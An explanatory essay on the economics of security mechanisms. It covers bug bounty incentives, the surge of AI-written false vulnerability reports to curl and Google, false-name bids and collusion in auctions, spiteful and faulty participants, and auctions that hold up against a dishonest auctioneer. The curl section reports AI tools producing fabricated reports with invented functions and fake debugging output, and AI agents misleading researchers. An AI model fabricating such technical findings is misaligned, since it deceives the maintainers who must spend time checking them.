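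A finder may be able to report a flaw to the company and then sell it to criminals, who can use it until the patch comes out. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if attackers exploit the flaw before then. If the company withholds $5,000 and criminals would pay $4,000, the finder loses money by selling, provided that the company is sure to notice the attack. If it notices only half of such attacks, the finder can expect to lose only $2,500 of the reward on average, so selling is profitable.

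*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a firm that sets a reward for hackers who may be tempted to misuse a flaw instead of reporting it. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, studied the market with researchers from MIT and Harvard. They concluded in *The Wolves of Vuln Street* that encouraging better tools for finding flaws is a more efficient way to deplete attackers' stockpiles of flaws than raising rewards.

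### Many hunters and one prize

The discussion so far has covered finders who already have a flaw. A bounty must also persuade people to start looking, even though they may find nothing or come second. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models this decision, and an earlier version was specifically about bug bounties. Each of *n* hunters has a private cost of searching. Each hunter who searches finds the flaw with probability *q*, and one finder, chosen at random, gets the whole prize *V*. As in an all-pay auction, the losers don't recover their costs.

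In equilibrium, hunters search only if their cost is below a threshold *c*. Let *F(c)* be the share of hunters with costs below it. The threshold satisfies

*c = V × [1 − (1 − qF(c))ⁿ] / [nF(c)]*

The numerator is the chance that someone finds the flaw, and the denominator is the expected number of searchers. The ratio is each searcher's chance of winning, so a searcher at the threshold expects to break even.

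Suppose ten hunters have costs spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and each has a one-half chance of finding the flaw. The formula gives these results for two prizes:

| | Prize of $10,000 | Prize of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a hunter searches | $2,790 | $4,260 |
| Average number of hunters searching | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Chance that someone finds the flaw | 78% | 91% |
| Average number of duplicate finds | 0.6 | 1.2 |

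Doubling the prize adds 13 percentage points to the chance of success and doubles the duplicated work. The increase is worthwhile only if finding the flaw is worth more than about $79,000 to the company.

Inviting more hunters usually helps, but each newcomer reduces everyone else's chance of winning. In one of Gersbach and his co-authors' examples, most hunters have costs close to the prize and only a few have much lower costs. The chance that someone finds the flaw is 31.1% with two hunters, 29.2% with four and 29.9% with six. These losses hardly matter, and they disappear if the flaw is hard enough to find, because hunters then have less reason to worry that someone else will win the prize.

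More importantly, the chance of success in a very large crowd approaches certainty only if some hunters have almost no costs, for example because they enjoy the search. If costs range from $2,500 to $12,500 instead of starting at zero, a $10,000 prize attracts an average of only 3.2 searchers however many people hear about it. The chance of success rises from 48% with ten hunters to 79% with a thousand, but never reaches 80%. *Crowdsearch* also shows that giving one finder the whole prize maximises the chance of success, although the company may do better with another arrangement once it counts its payouts.

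A follow-up, *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), proposes that the organiser insert some artificial bugs. The organiser can safely offer these for hunters to find, unlike a flaw planted by a dishonest engineer.

### Reports that are wrong

The race model assumes that hunters report only real flaws. In practice, a report may be false, and the company has to spend time checking it. This went badly for curl, a free program for transferring data. Its founder, Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that perhaps thirty billion copies are in use. From 2019, curl's bounty offered $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, quotes Stenberg as saying that this is "why every report is labeled critical".

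Hunters exaggerate severity for the same reason that the warehouse manager exaggerated his losses. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls it basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem. A programme can deal with this by ranking the flaws itself, as curl does, but it still has to read each report.

It is harder to make hunters check that a flaw exists. Suppose a hunter's software produces 100 possible flaws, of which ten are real and worth $500 each. Testing each one costs the hunter $15. The programme could require a $20 deposit with every report and keep it if the report is wrong.

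| What the hunter does | Profit without deposits | Profit with $20 deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sends all 100 reports | $5,000 | $3,200 |
| Tests them and sends the ten real ones | $3,500 | $3,500 |

Without deposits, testing costs the hunter $1,500 and earns nothing, because the programme pays for the same ten flaws either way. In general, if a share *p* of the candidates are real, the hunter tests them only if the deposit exceeds the cost of a test divided by *1 − p*. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) cites work by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, whose 2016 paper refers to this problem in its title as misaligned incentives for validating reports.

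Programmes can also encourage testing without taking anyone's money:

- *Limits on submissions.* If the hunter may send only ten reports, ten untested ones contain one real flaw on average and earn $500. Testing all the candidates first still earns $3,500.
- *Rewards for accuracy.* If the programme pays $500 per flaw to hunters whose reports are mostly right and $100 to everyone else, sending all 100 earns $1,000.
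- *Reputation.* If the programme reads reports from reliable hunters first, a hunter with a poor record waits longer and is more likely to lose the reward to someone else.

All three depend on hunters keeping the same identity. Stenberg tried banning people who sent him worthless AI-written reports, but they could open a new account the next day. He also asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. A programme can treat new accounts as unreliable until their owners prove otherwise, but this discourages skilled newcomers.

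Deposits work even against people with many accounts, but Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl. He argued that international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. The amounts also matter. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each real bug, so a reporter would need to be right at least half the time to break even. In curl's good years only about one report in six was a confirmed vulnerability, so the average reporter would have lost almost $7 per report. The reader added that the fees might be a "cash cow", which would give a programme a reason to reject valid reports.

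### What AI did to the market

AI made false reports take almost no effort to write. In May 2025 curl received a detailed account of an attack on its HTTP/3 code, with output from a debugging tool. The function it described didn't exist, and the output was fake. The share of reports to curl that identified real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, so the team had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after it had paid over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's documentation as saying that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

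Within weeks the reports improved. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, gives figures that allow a comparison:

| Period | Reward | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Baseline | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double the baseline | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Stenberg doesn't credit the end of the bounty for the change. When someone asked what had changed, he replied under his online name, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". HackerOne's figures also suggest that money wasn't the only cause of the bad reports, because Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties too and saw no comparable rise during 2025. The table shows more clearly that by spring 2026 outsiders were reporting roughly four times as many real vulnerabilities in curl as before 2025, without being paid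 for any of them.

The good reports then became a burden themselves. Each takes hours or days to assess, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, and few include a fix. The project published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release in October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. A week later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described about ten new reports a day. The project also reduced to two the number of proposed code changes a contributor may have open at once. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess them.

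Some flaws are now found without bounty hunters. The AI company Anthropic scans important open-source projects for free, and curl joined the scheme after Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, reports that the team had since confirmed five and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs.

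Google raised its top reward for an Android flaw to $1.5 million, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), and cut some payments for flaws in its Chrome browser. A complete attack on Chrome still earns up to $250,000, SecurityWeek reports. Google expected to pay out more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, it also asked for short reports with a working demonstration of the flaw. Such a demonstration makes false reports harder to produce and helps reviewers confirm real flaws faster.

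Lower prices for easily found flaws are what Gersbach and colleagues' model would suggest. For a very large crowd, the best prize is

*V = W × c × ln(Wq/c) / (Wq − c)*

where *W* is what finding the flaw is worth to the company and *c* is now the cost of the cheapest hunter. If the flaw is worth $100,000, *q* is one half and the cheapest search costs $2,500, the best prize is about $15,800, and someone finds the flaw 95% of the time. If AI cuts the cheapest search to $250, the best prize falls to about $2,700, and the chance of success rises to 99.5%. But this model leaves out the cost of reading reports, which is now the main problem.

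That burden forced Google to go further and, from 1 October 2026, stop accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google said the "vast majority" of automated reports were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had already complained in March about invented bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, has also paused submissions.

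Yet in the same month, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) described the AI-assisted reports that curl receives as typically accurate. Google still paid for reports and curl didn't, so the two may have attracted different people. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, the security chief of the firm Sophos blames the slop on amateurs, experienced researchers misled by their AI agents, and developers who automate the whole process. The two projects may also count differently. Even at curl's best rate, about 85% of reports don't describe vulnerabilities, although many describe real bugs. A programme that counted all of those reports as invalid could accurately say that the vast majority of the reports it received were invalid.

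Google has directed researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for a finished fix makes more sense when flaws are easy to find and maintainers have little time.

Tools that make flaws easier to find also affect the choice between reporting and selling. Stenberg says that several people often run the same tools and send him the same flaw. A finder who expects this has little reason to wait for a higher reward, and a criminal should pay less for a flaw that someone else may soon report. In the first case in the earlier table, if the illegal price fell from $40,000 to $25,000, selling would be worth only $5,000 and the finder would report the flaw. But criminals can run the tools too, and Stenberg warned in April that they could find many flaws before the projects had time to fix them.

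## Auctions that withstand collusion, false identities and failures

People Stenberg banned from curl's bug bounty could open a new account the next day. A second account can be worth much more in an auction, because it can change what its owner wins and pays.

Suppose headquarters auctions two response teams with the VCG mechanism, which charges each winner the loss its presence causes the others. X benefits only if it gets both teams, which would let it prevent a loss of $10,000. Y would prevent a loss of $3,000 with one team or $6,000 with both. If X and Y bid honestly, X gets both teams and pays $6,000.

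Y can instead register as two bidders, Y1 and Y2, who each offer 10 for one team. Their bids add up to 20, so they beat X. The other bidders' winning bids would total 10 without Y1, and they still total 10 with Y1 because Y2 wins a team, so Y1 pays nothing. Y2 pays nothing for the same reason. Y gets both teams free, and the loss prevented falls from 10 to 6.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call bids made under false identities *false-name bids*. Two separate sites that each value one team at 3 could get the same result by agreeing to bid 10 each, and they would pay nothing. Micali and Valiant (2008), in *Resilient Mechanisms For Truly Combinatorial Auctions*, describe a version of this collusion by Ausubel and Milgrom in which the two colluders value the goods at almost nothing. The auctioneer can't detect the fraud from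 the bids, because two honest sites that each valued a team at 10 would bid the same amounts and also pay nothing.

Y does need a rough idea of X's value:

| Y's bid under each name | Result | Y's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X wins | 0 |
| 6 | Y wins and pays 4 + 4 | −2 |
| 8 | Y wins and pays 2 + 2 | 2 |
| 10 | Y wins and pays nothing | 6 |

The trick can also fail if a third site bids. If that site honestly bid 8 for one team, Y would pay 8 under each of its two names, or 16 in total for teams worth 6.

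### Rules that make extra names useless

Y gains from a second name because X's bid is all or nothing. Adding Y1 to an auction with X leaves the highest possible total at 10, but adding Y2 as well raises it to 20. Yokoo and colleagues prove that VCG is safe from false names if a newcomer never adds more to the total when more bidders are present than when fewer are. Identical teams meet this condition if no site values its second team more than its first. Hospitals A and B in the earlier example meet it, but C, with its two buildings, doesn't.

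The reported values must also meet the condition, so a planner could refuse any bid that values the second team above the first. That would keep out false names, but it would also stop C from reporting what it needs.

No rule can avoid such losses altogether. Yokoo and colleagues prove that a combinatorial auction can't be both efficient and *false-name-proof*, meaning that each participant does best by bidding honestly under one name. Their proof works with these numbers:

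1. P values the first team at 10, R values the second at 10, and Q values only the pair, at 11. An efficient auction gives P and R one team each. P would still win after claiming any value above 1, so a truthful auction can't charge P more than about 1. The same goes for R.
2. Suppose that R drops out and P now values each team at 10. P should get both, and can't pay more than about 2 for them, because otherwise P would pose as both P and R.
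3. Now suppose that P values each team at only 5. The pair should go to Q, who values it at 11. But P can claim 10 for each team, win both for about 2 and gain 8.

The simplest false-name-proof rule is to sell everything as one bundle in a second-price auction, where an extra bid can only raise the price its bidder pays. With the three hospitals, A would win both teams and prevent a loss of 12 instead of the possible 16. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a rule that did better than the single bundle in simulations, though it isn't always efficient either.

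Alternatively, the planner can verify who the bidders are and keep VCG. For the hospitals, this would save $4,000 compared with selling the bundle, so it would be worthwhile if each of the three checks cost less than about $1,300. Headquarters already knows its own hospitals, but Yokoo and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to identify every participant on the open internet. The puzzle auction avoids this problem because a bidder must do a separate computation for each extra name.

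Neither identity checks nor false-name-proof rules stop real bidders from colluding. Suppose two sites each value the nearer of two teams at 10, the other at 9 and the pair at 18. If they bid honestly under VCG, each gets its nearer team, pays 8 and gains 2. If each claims to have no use for the farther team, they get the same teams but pay nothing and gain 10 each.

### Posted prices

Collusion is even simpler when there is only one team. In the first example, the managers of the port, the substation and the warehouse valued the team at 9, 7 and 4. If the substation manager bids 4 instead of 7, the port manager pays 4 instead of 7. The substation manager would have lost anyway, so the two can share the saving of 3.

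Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, call a mechanism *t-truthful* if no group of up to *t* participants can raise its combined gain by lying, even if members can pay one another. They study cases where each participant either gets what it wants or doesn't. In these cases, a mechanism that withstands collusion by any two participants must offer each participant a take-it-or-leave-it price that doesn't depend on anyone's bid. Such a *posted price* withstands collusion by groups of any size.

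The proof compares one colluder's loss from a small lie with the other's gain. For small lies, the liar's loss grows roughly with the square of the lie. If the lie could affect a partner's chance of winning, the partner's gain would grow in proportion to the lie. A small enough lie would then leave the pair better off, so in a 2-truthful mechanism one participant's bid can't affect another's offer.

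This is a severe restriction when resources are scarce. Suppose three sites might need one team and the planner wants to guarantee at least half of the best possible value. If only the port needs the team, the port must get it at least half the time, and the same goes for the other two sites. Because the offers can't depend on the bids, the planner would have to hand out an average of 1.5 teams when all three sites need the team. The guarantee gets worse with more sites, and Goldberg and Hartline show that no fixed fraction is possible.

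A lottery among the sites that accept the price makes collusion profitable again. At a price of 6, the port would gain 3 from winning and the substation would gain 1, so their expected joint gain from an even draw is 2. If the substation declines, the port wins for certain and they have 3 to share. A lottery also rewards false names, since each extra name gives a site another chance to win.

The same logic applies when the planner is buying. The three contractors could repair the relay for 4, 7 and 9, and the second could raise the first one's payment from 7 to 9 by asking for 9. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* finds that a buyer of identical units must offer a fixed price per unit if the sellers can trade both money and units among themselves. A fixed price of 6 would get the relay repaired, but no contractor would accept 3, so the relay would stay broken.

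Some designs use a weaker condition called *group-strategyproofness*, which only requires that whenever a lie helps one member of a group, it hurts another. Goldberg and Hartline show that this gives little protection. A hundred sites can share a defence that costs $100, and the mechanism finds the largest group willing to split the cost equally. One site values the defence at $100, 98 value it at $1 and the last values it at 99 cents. If they are honest, the first site pays the whole $100 and gains nothing. If the last site claims $1, everyone pays $1. The liar loses a cent and the first site gains $99, so a small bribe makes the lie worthwhile for both.

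Recent work often uses posted prices. In *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, Wu (2025) looks for the mechanism that best protects the seller's revenue in the worst case, whether bidders collude or are honest. The solution is to post a price and then run a *knockout auction*, which colluders would otherwise hold privately to decide which of them gets the item. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) assumes that the auctioneer has information about who is colluding. Its mechanism uses honest bidders' bids to set one price for all winners. It can't simply use all of those bids, because an honest winner could then lower the price by bidding less.

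### Safety in numbers

Goldberg and Hartline avoid their own impossibility result by accepting a small chance that collusion will succeed. Their method works when many identical units are for sale, because a few colluders then have little effect on total demand.

To sell *k* units, the auctioneer puts each bidder in a sample with probability 1/*k* and sets the price at the highest bid in the sample. The auctioneer then counts the bidders willing to pay that price and rounds the count up to the next number on a randomly chosen scale, such as 50, 100, 200. If the rounded count is no more than *k*, the auctioneer offers everyone that price. Otherwise, the auctioneer makes offers at random, so that about *k*/2 willing bidders receive one. If more than *k* still accept, the auctioneer instead runs an ordinary auction in which the winners pay the highest losing bid.

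The rounding hides small changes. Suppose 90 bidders would pay the price and three of them collude. They can only move the count between 87 and 93, and every number in that range rounds to 100 on this scale. A random scale has a step between 87 and 93 with probability log₂(93/87), or about 10%. With 900 willing bidders, the probability is only 1%.

The auction is proven to achieve only one thirty-second of the best possible value on average, though the actual result may be much better. It suits a resource with thousands of small units, such as bandwidth, but not one with very few, such as two response teams.

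### Revenue despite collusion

Micali and Valiant guarantee the auctioneer a minimum average revenue without trying to stop bidders from colluding. The minimum is a certain share of a benchmark calculated from the independent bidders alone.

The benchmark leaves out the independent bidder with the highest value for any combination of items and takes the highest total value the rest could reach. For a single item, this is the second-highest value. If the three hospitals are independent, the benchmark leaves out A, whose value of 12 for the pair is the highest, and equals 11, the highest total B and C could reach.

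The auctioneer first runs VCG, then draws one random fraction and raises each winner's price by that fraction of the highest total the other bidders could have reached. A winner whose bid doesn't cover the new price gets nothing, and those items go unused. The mechanism is truthful for an independent bidder because a bidder's own report doesn't affect its price for a given combination of items.

On average, revenue is at least 1/*c* of the benchmark, where *c* is the solution above 2 of

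*e^(c − 2) = cμ*

and *μ* is the number of bidders or items, whichever is smaller. The guaranteed share is about 24% when *μ* is 2, 16% when it is 10 and 11% when it is 100. Micali and Valiant also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a much larger share when *μ* is large.

In the example with X and Y, the guarantee is trivial because only X is independent, and removing X leaves a benchmark of zero. The higher prices still help. Y's two names would now pay a combined average of about 5.7, which cuts Y's gain from 6 to about 0.3. But if X and Y are honest, X's new price is too high 13% of the time, and then the auction allocates neither team. That is a serious drawback for a defender who cares more about protection than revenue.

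The guarantee holds for every combination of bids by the colluders, so it doesn't matter how they coordinate. This is useful when software places the bids, because programs that learn from repeated auctions might settle on low bids without any agreement between their owners.

Chen, Micali and Valiant go further in *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions* and try to use what colluders know. Each bidder names its partners, the items its group wants, and the prices at which it believes it could sell the items. The bidder whose proposed sale would raise the most becomes the dealer. The auctioneer then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the dealer's group the items it asked for, for free, or carry out the proposed sale.

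Suppose the dealer proposes to sell one team to hospital A for 8 and the other to B for 6, and the next-best proposal would raise 10. If the coin selects the sale and both hospitals accept, the dealer pays 10 and collects 14. If A refuses, the dealer collects only 6, pays the 10 and owes a further 8, for a loss of 12. Dealers therefore have reason to propose only prices they expect the buyers to accept.

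Even if all the bidders collude, revenue plus the total value to the bidders averages at least about a sixth of the highest value that the best-informed group knew how to achieve. This guarantee assumes that every group avoids strategies that are clearly worse than others, but doesn't require honest bidding to be the best strategy. An earlier mechanism, which Chen and colleagues summarise, guarantees revenue of at least half what the best-informed independent bidder knew the others would pay.

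Headquarters can draw on what site managers know about one another, which is appealing. But the newer guarantee applies to the sum of value and revenue, so a mechanism could meet it by collecting a lot of money while sending the teams to the wrong sites. Chen and her co-authors argue that a government can spend the revenue on roads and hospitals. A headquarters that charges its own units, however, raises no new money from them.

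### Bidders who want their rivals to lose

A bidder may act alone to harm a rival. In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham study bidders who care partly about their own profit and partly about their competitors' losses. These bidders may be malicious, or they may expect to benefit later from a weaker competitor.

The argument for honesty in a second-price auction assumed that losers don't care what the winner pays. Suppose the substation manager, whose value is 7, gives a weight of 80% to his own profit and 20% to the port's loss. He believes that the port will bid honestly and that its value could be anything from 0 to 10. If he bids 7.1, there is a 1% chance that the port's bid lies between 7 and 7.1, and he then wins at a loss of at most 0.1. There is a 29% chance that the port bids more, and it then pays 0.1 extra. The second effect is much larger, so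 he should raise his bid. His best bid is

*0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6*

If the port's value is 7.3, the substation now wins the team, even though the team would have prevented more damage at the port. If both managers are equally spiteful, each bids more than the team is worth to them, but the manager with the higher value still wins. Misallocation is therefore a particular risk when some bidders are more spiteful than others, which is the case *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* examines.

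*The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (2003) also finds that spiteful bidders should bid above their values in second-price auctions, and argues that spite explains odd results in laboratory auctions better than the leading alternative explanations. In Nishimura, Cason and colleagues' *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions* (2007), bidders know one another's values, and a spiteful bidder overbids when the rival's value is higher.

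In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so a losing bidder can't directly raise the winner's payment. Brandt and his co-authors found that spite pushes bids in this auction closer to true values. They also found that a second-price auction raises more money than a first-price one when bidders are even slightly spiteful, provided they still care about their own profit. In a defence auction, the sites that need protection pay that extra money.

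Posted prices remove the temptation to bid up a rival's price, since no bid can affect what a rival pays. In *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, Tang and Sandholm (2012) design an auction that maximises revenue from spiteful bidders and sometimes pays the losers when another bidder wins. A planner who suspects that one of the losers is an intruder is unlikely to want to pay them.

### Participants who may do anything

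Unlike spiteful bidders, who have a consistent aim, up to *k* of the *n* participants in *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) may behave in any way at all. They may be confused, or malicious people who want the mechanism to fail, and nobody knows who they are.

Eliaz requires each non-faulty participant's strategy to be best whatever the faulty ones do, as long as the other non-faulty participants follow theirs. The outcome must also be correct despite the faults. A second-price auction meets only the first requirement. Honest bidding remains best for everyone else, but one faulty bidder who bids far too much still takes the team away from the site that needs it.

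Participants may know one another's situations even when the planner doesn't, and Eliaz's solution uses this knowledge. Suppose seven site managers can all see where the damage is, and intruders control up to two of their accounts. Each manager reports everyone's preferences, proposes a site for the team and picks a whole number.

- If at least five agree on the preferences and on a site that is right given those preferences, the team goes there. Two intruders can't prevent this.
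- If exactly four agree, the other three can override them by agreeing on an alternative. They succeed only if, according to the preferences that the four reported, none of the three would gain from the change. At least one of the three must be sound, so two intruders can't do this alone.
- In all other cases, whoever picked the highest number decides. This rule keeps disagreement from becoming an equilibrium, because someone would always want to pick a higher number.

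The method works with at least three participants if *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1 and the planner's goal meets two conditions. First, the planner must accept any outcome that at least *n* − 1 participants rank first. Second, if a change in preferences makes a previously acceptable outcome unacceptable, there must be an alternative that more than *k* participants originally liked no better than that outcome, and that at least one of them now prefers to it.

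The assumption that managers know one another's preferences is much stronger than any the second-price auction needs. Eliaz also acknowledges that the mechanism may have other, undesirable equilibria if participants believe nobody is faulty. The contest over the highest number seems particularly hard to imagine in a real emergency. *Direct Implementation* gives a reason to use simpler mechanisms when participants dislike telling even white lies.

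### Paying for results

Participants sometimes fail at the task they are assigned. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, study a planner who assigns a task to one of several contractors. Each contractor privately knows its cost and its chance of success. If the planner chose whoever claimed the highest chance of success and paid a fixed fee for success, a contractor with no costs would always claim to be certain of success.

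The usual VCG payment has the same flaw. It rewards a contractor for the value it brings to the planner, which here depends on the chance of success that the contractor itself reports. Porter and his co-authors replace that reported chance with the actual result. If *V* is the value of the completed task, the chosen contractor receives

*V × (1 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails) − M*

where *M* is the expected net value of the best alternative contractor. In their example, *V* is 210:

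| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Contractor 3 gets the job. It receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so after its costs it expects a gain of 19. If contractor 1 falsely claimed to be certain of success, it would win the job but receive 81 for success and pay 129 for failure. With its real 50% chance of success, it would expect to lose 54.

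The same payment deters deliberate failure. If contractor 3 took the job and did nothing, it would save its cost of 60 but owe 110 for certain. If the planner had paid in advance based on the reports, doing nothing would have been the most profitable choice. Porter and colleagues concentrate on contractors who try their best, but note that many of their results also hold for those who may fail on purpose. They leave irrational contractors, who act against their own interests, to later work. The payment might not deter an intruder who had hacked a contractor and wanted the relay to stay broken, because the contractor would owe the 110.

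Honest contractors also bear a large risk. Contractor 3 has a one in ten chance of losing 170, including its costs. The theory assumes that it cares only about its average profit, but a small firm might refuse such a contract.

The method extends to several tasks if their values add up, but it becomes expensive when tasks are useful only together. Suppose that restoring power requires both a cable and a transformer, that only one contractor can supply each, and that the finished job is worth 3. Each contractor's cost could be 0 or 2. If one contractor's cost is 2 and the other's is 0, the job is still worth doing, so the planner must pay the first contractor at least 2. A contractor whose cost is 0 could claim 2, so it must receive at least 2 as well. When both costs are 0, the planner therefore pays at least 4 for a job worth 3. Porter and his co-authors prove that, for tasks like these,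 no mechanism can combine truthfulness, voluntary participation and efficiency without sometimes leaving the planner worse off.

They show that the planner can avoid such losses by checking what the contractors actually spent, reimbursing those costs and adding a small bonus that depends on the overall result. This works even when one task can't start until another has succeeded, and the planner keeps almost all of the expected benefit. However, honesty is then each contractor's best strategy only if the others are honest too, and someone has to audit the bills.

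## Auctions that withstand a dishonest auctioneer

The payment rules described so far work only if whoever runs the auction follows them. Suppose the port bids 9 and the substation bids 7 in a sealed second-price auction for one response team. The port should pay 7, but the auctioneer can invent a bid of 8.9 and charge the port that amount. The port manager learns only that he has won and what he owes, so he cannot tell whether the bid of 8.9 was real.

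A contractor that ran the auction for a share of the payments would have a reason to invent bids, and so does headquarters when it is buying. In the reverse auction with quotes of 4, 7 and 9, headquarters should pay the cheapest contractor 7, but an invented quote of 4.1 would cut that payment to 4.1. Contractors who suspect this will quote more than their costs.

Some auctioneers do cheat. Akbarpour and Li (*Credible Auctions*, 2020) quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. They also cite a report that some online advertising auctioneers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

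An auctioneer can also misuse real bids. In *Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design*, Naor, Pinkas and Sumner imagine a bidder who offers $1,000 and wins for $600, only for the same auctioneer to offer an identical item the next day with a minimum price of $999. In defence, leaked bids could do more harm outside the auction than within it. Units bid most where they expect to lose most, so an intruder who copied the bids would have a list of targets ranked by value.

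### What makes an auction credible

Akbarpour and Li assume that the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately. A deviation from the rules is *safe* if everything each bidder observes could also have happened under the rules, given some bids from the others. An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer expects to do at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation. Charging the port 8.9 is safe and profitable, so the second-price auction is not credible.

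If all the bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, a dishonest auctioneer would no longer be a problem, but an eavesdropper would learn the list of targets. In the emulated naval radio network, every ship heard every broadcast, so any ship could in principle have checked the auctioneer's sums.

Akbarpour and Li's main result is a trilemma. Among optimal auctions, meaning those with the highest expected revenue, none is sealed-bid, truthful and credible at once. Each standard auction has two of the three properties:

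| Auction, with the best minimum price | Sealed-bid | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The result assumes that only winners pay and that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same known distribution.

In a credible sealed-bid auction, the winner's payment can depend only on the winner's own bid. To prove this, suppose that a winner who bids 9 would owe 6 or 8, depending on the other bids. An auctioneer who has seen all the bids can always charge 8, because some set of rival bids would explain that price. A credible sealed-bid auction must therefore be a form of first-price auction, which isn't truthful.

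An ascending auction avoids this problem because the auctioneer never learns the winner's value. Suppose that the port and the substation each have a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The auctioneer then earns the most on average by setting a minimum price of 5. If the substation drops out at 7, the auctioneer can sell to the port for 7, or pretend that the substation is still bidding and raise the price to 8. The port's value could be anything from 7 to 10, so it would stay in only two times in three, and the auctioneer would earn 5.33 on average, less than the 7 from selling honestly.

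Without a minimum price, if the substation dropped out at 3, an auctioneer who kept raising the price to 5 would earn 3.57 on average instead of 3. But a planner who wants the team to go out every time would not set a minimum of 5, because both values fall below 5 a quarter of the time. For that planner, the ascending auction is credible only if the auctioneer doesn't profit from the revenue.

It is also slow. If the price rises by 0.1 at a time, going from 5 to 10 takes 50 rounds, which may be too long in an emergency.

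Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller privately knows its cost of giving up the item. Such a seller can gain by manipulating the timing and the minimum price. The ascending auction remains credible.

### Commitments, and fines for invented bidders

Cryptography offers a way around the trilemma. To make a *commitment*, a bidder's software combines the bid with a random number to produce a code that reveals nothing about the bid. The bidder can later open the commitment by publishing the bid and the random number, but can't open it to a different bid without breaking the cryptography.

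Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, use this to run an auction in two rounds:

1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to every bidder.
2. Each bidder opens their commitment, and the auctioneer forwards the opened bids to everyone.
3. The highest opened bid wins, if it exceeds the minimum price. When all bidders have the same distribution of values, the winner pays the second-highest opened bid or the minimum price, whichever is higher.
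4. Anyone who failed to open a commitment pays a fine to the winner.

The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but has to choose their bids before seeing any real ones. If it had to open every fake bid, these bids would only raise the minimum price, which the auction already sets at the most profitable level. The danger is that the auctioneer commits to fake bids and then opens only the useful ones.

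Ferreira and Weinberg illustrate this with one real bidder, whose value is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The minimum price is 1, and the real bidder wins ties. The auctioneer commits to a fake bid of 2 and opens it only if the real bid is 2.

| Real bid | Honest revenue | Revenue with a fake bid, no fine | Revenue with a fake bid, fine of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

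The fine has to go to the winner, because an auctioneer who collected its own fines would lose nothing. Fake bidders could also disappear without paying, so in practice every bidder would have to leave a deposit.

The fine needed depends on how bidders' values are distributed. If there is a known maximum value, a fine just above it always works. A much smaller fine, equal to the minimum price, is enough if values have a *monotone hazard rate*, meaning that as the price rises, the remaining bidders never become less likely to drop out at the next small increase. Values spread evenly from 0 to 10 meet this condition and give a minimum price of 5, so the fine would be 5 for each unopened commitment, however many bidders there are.

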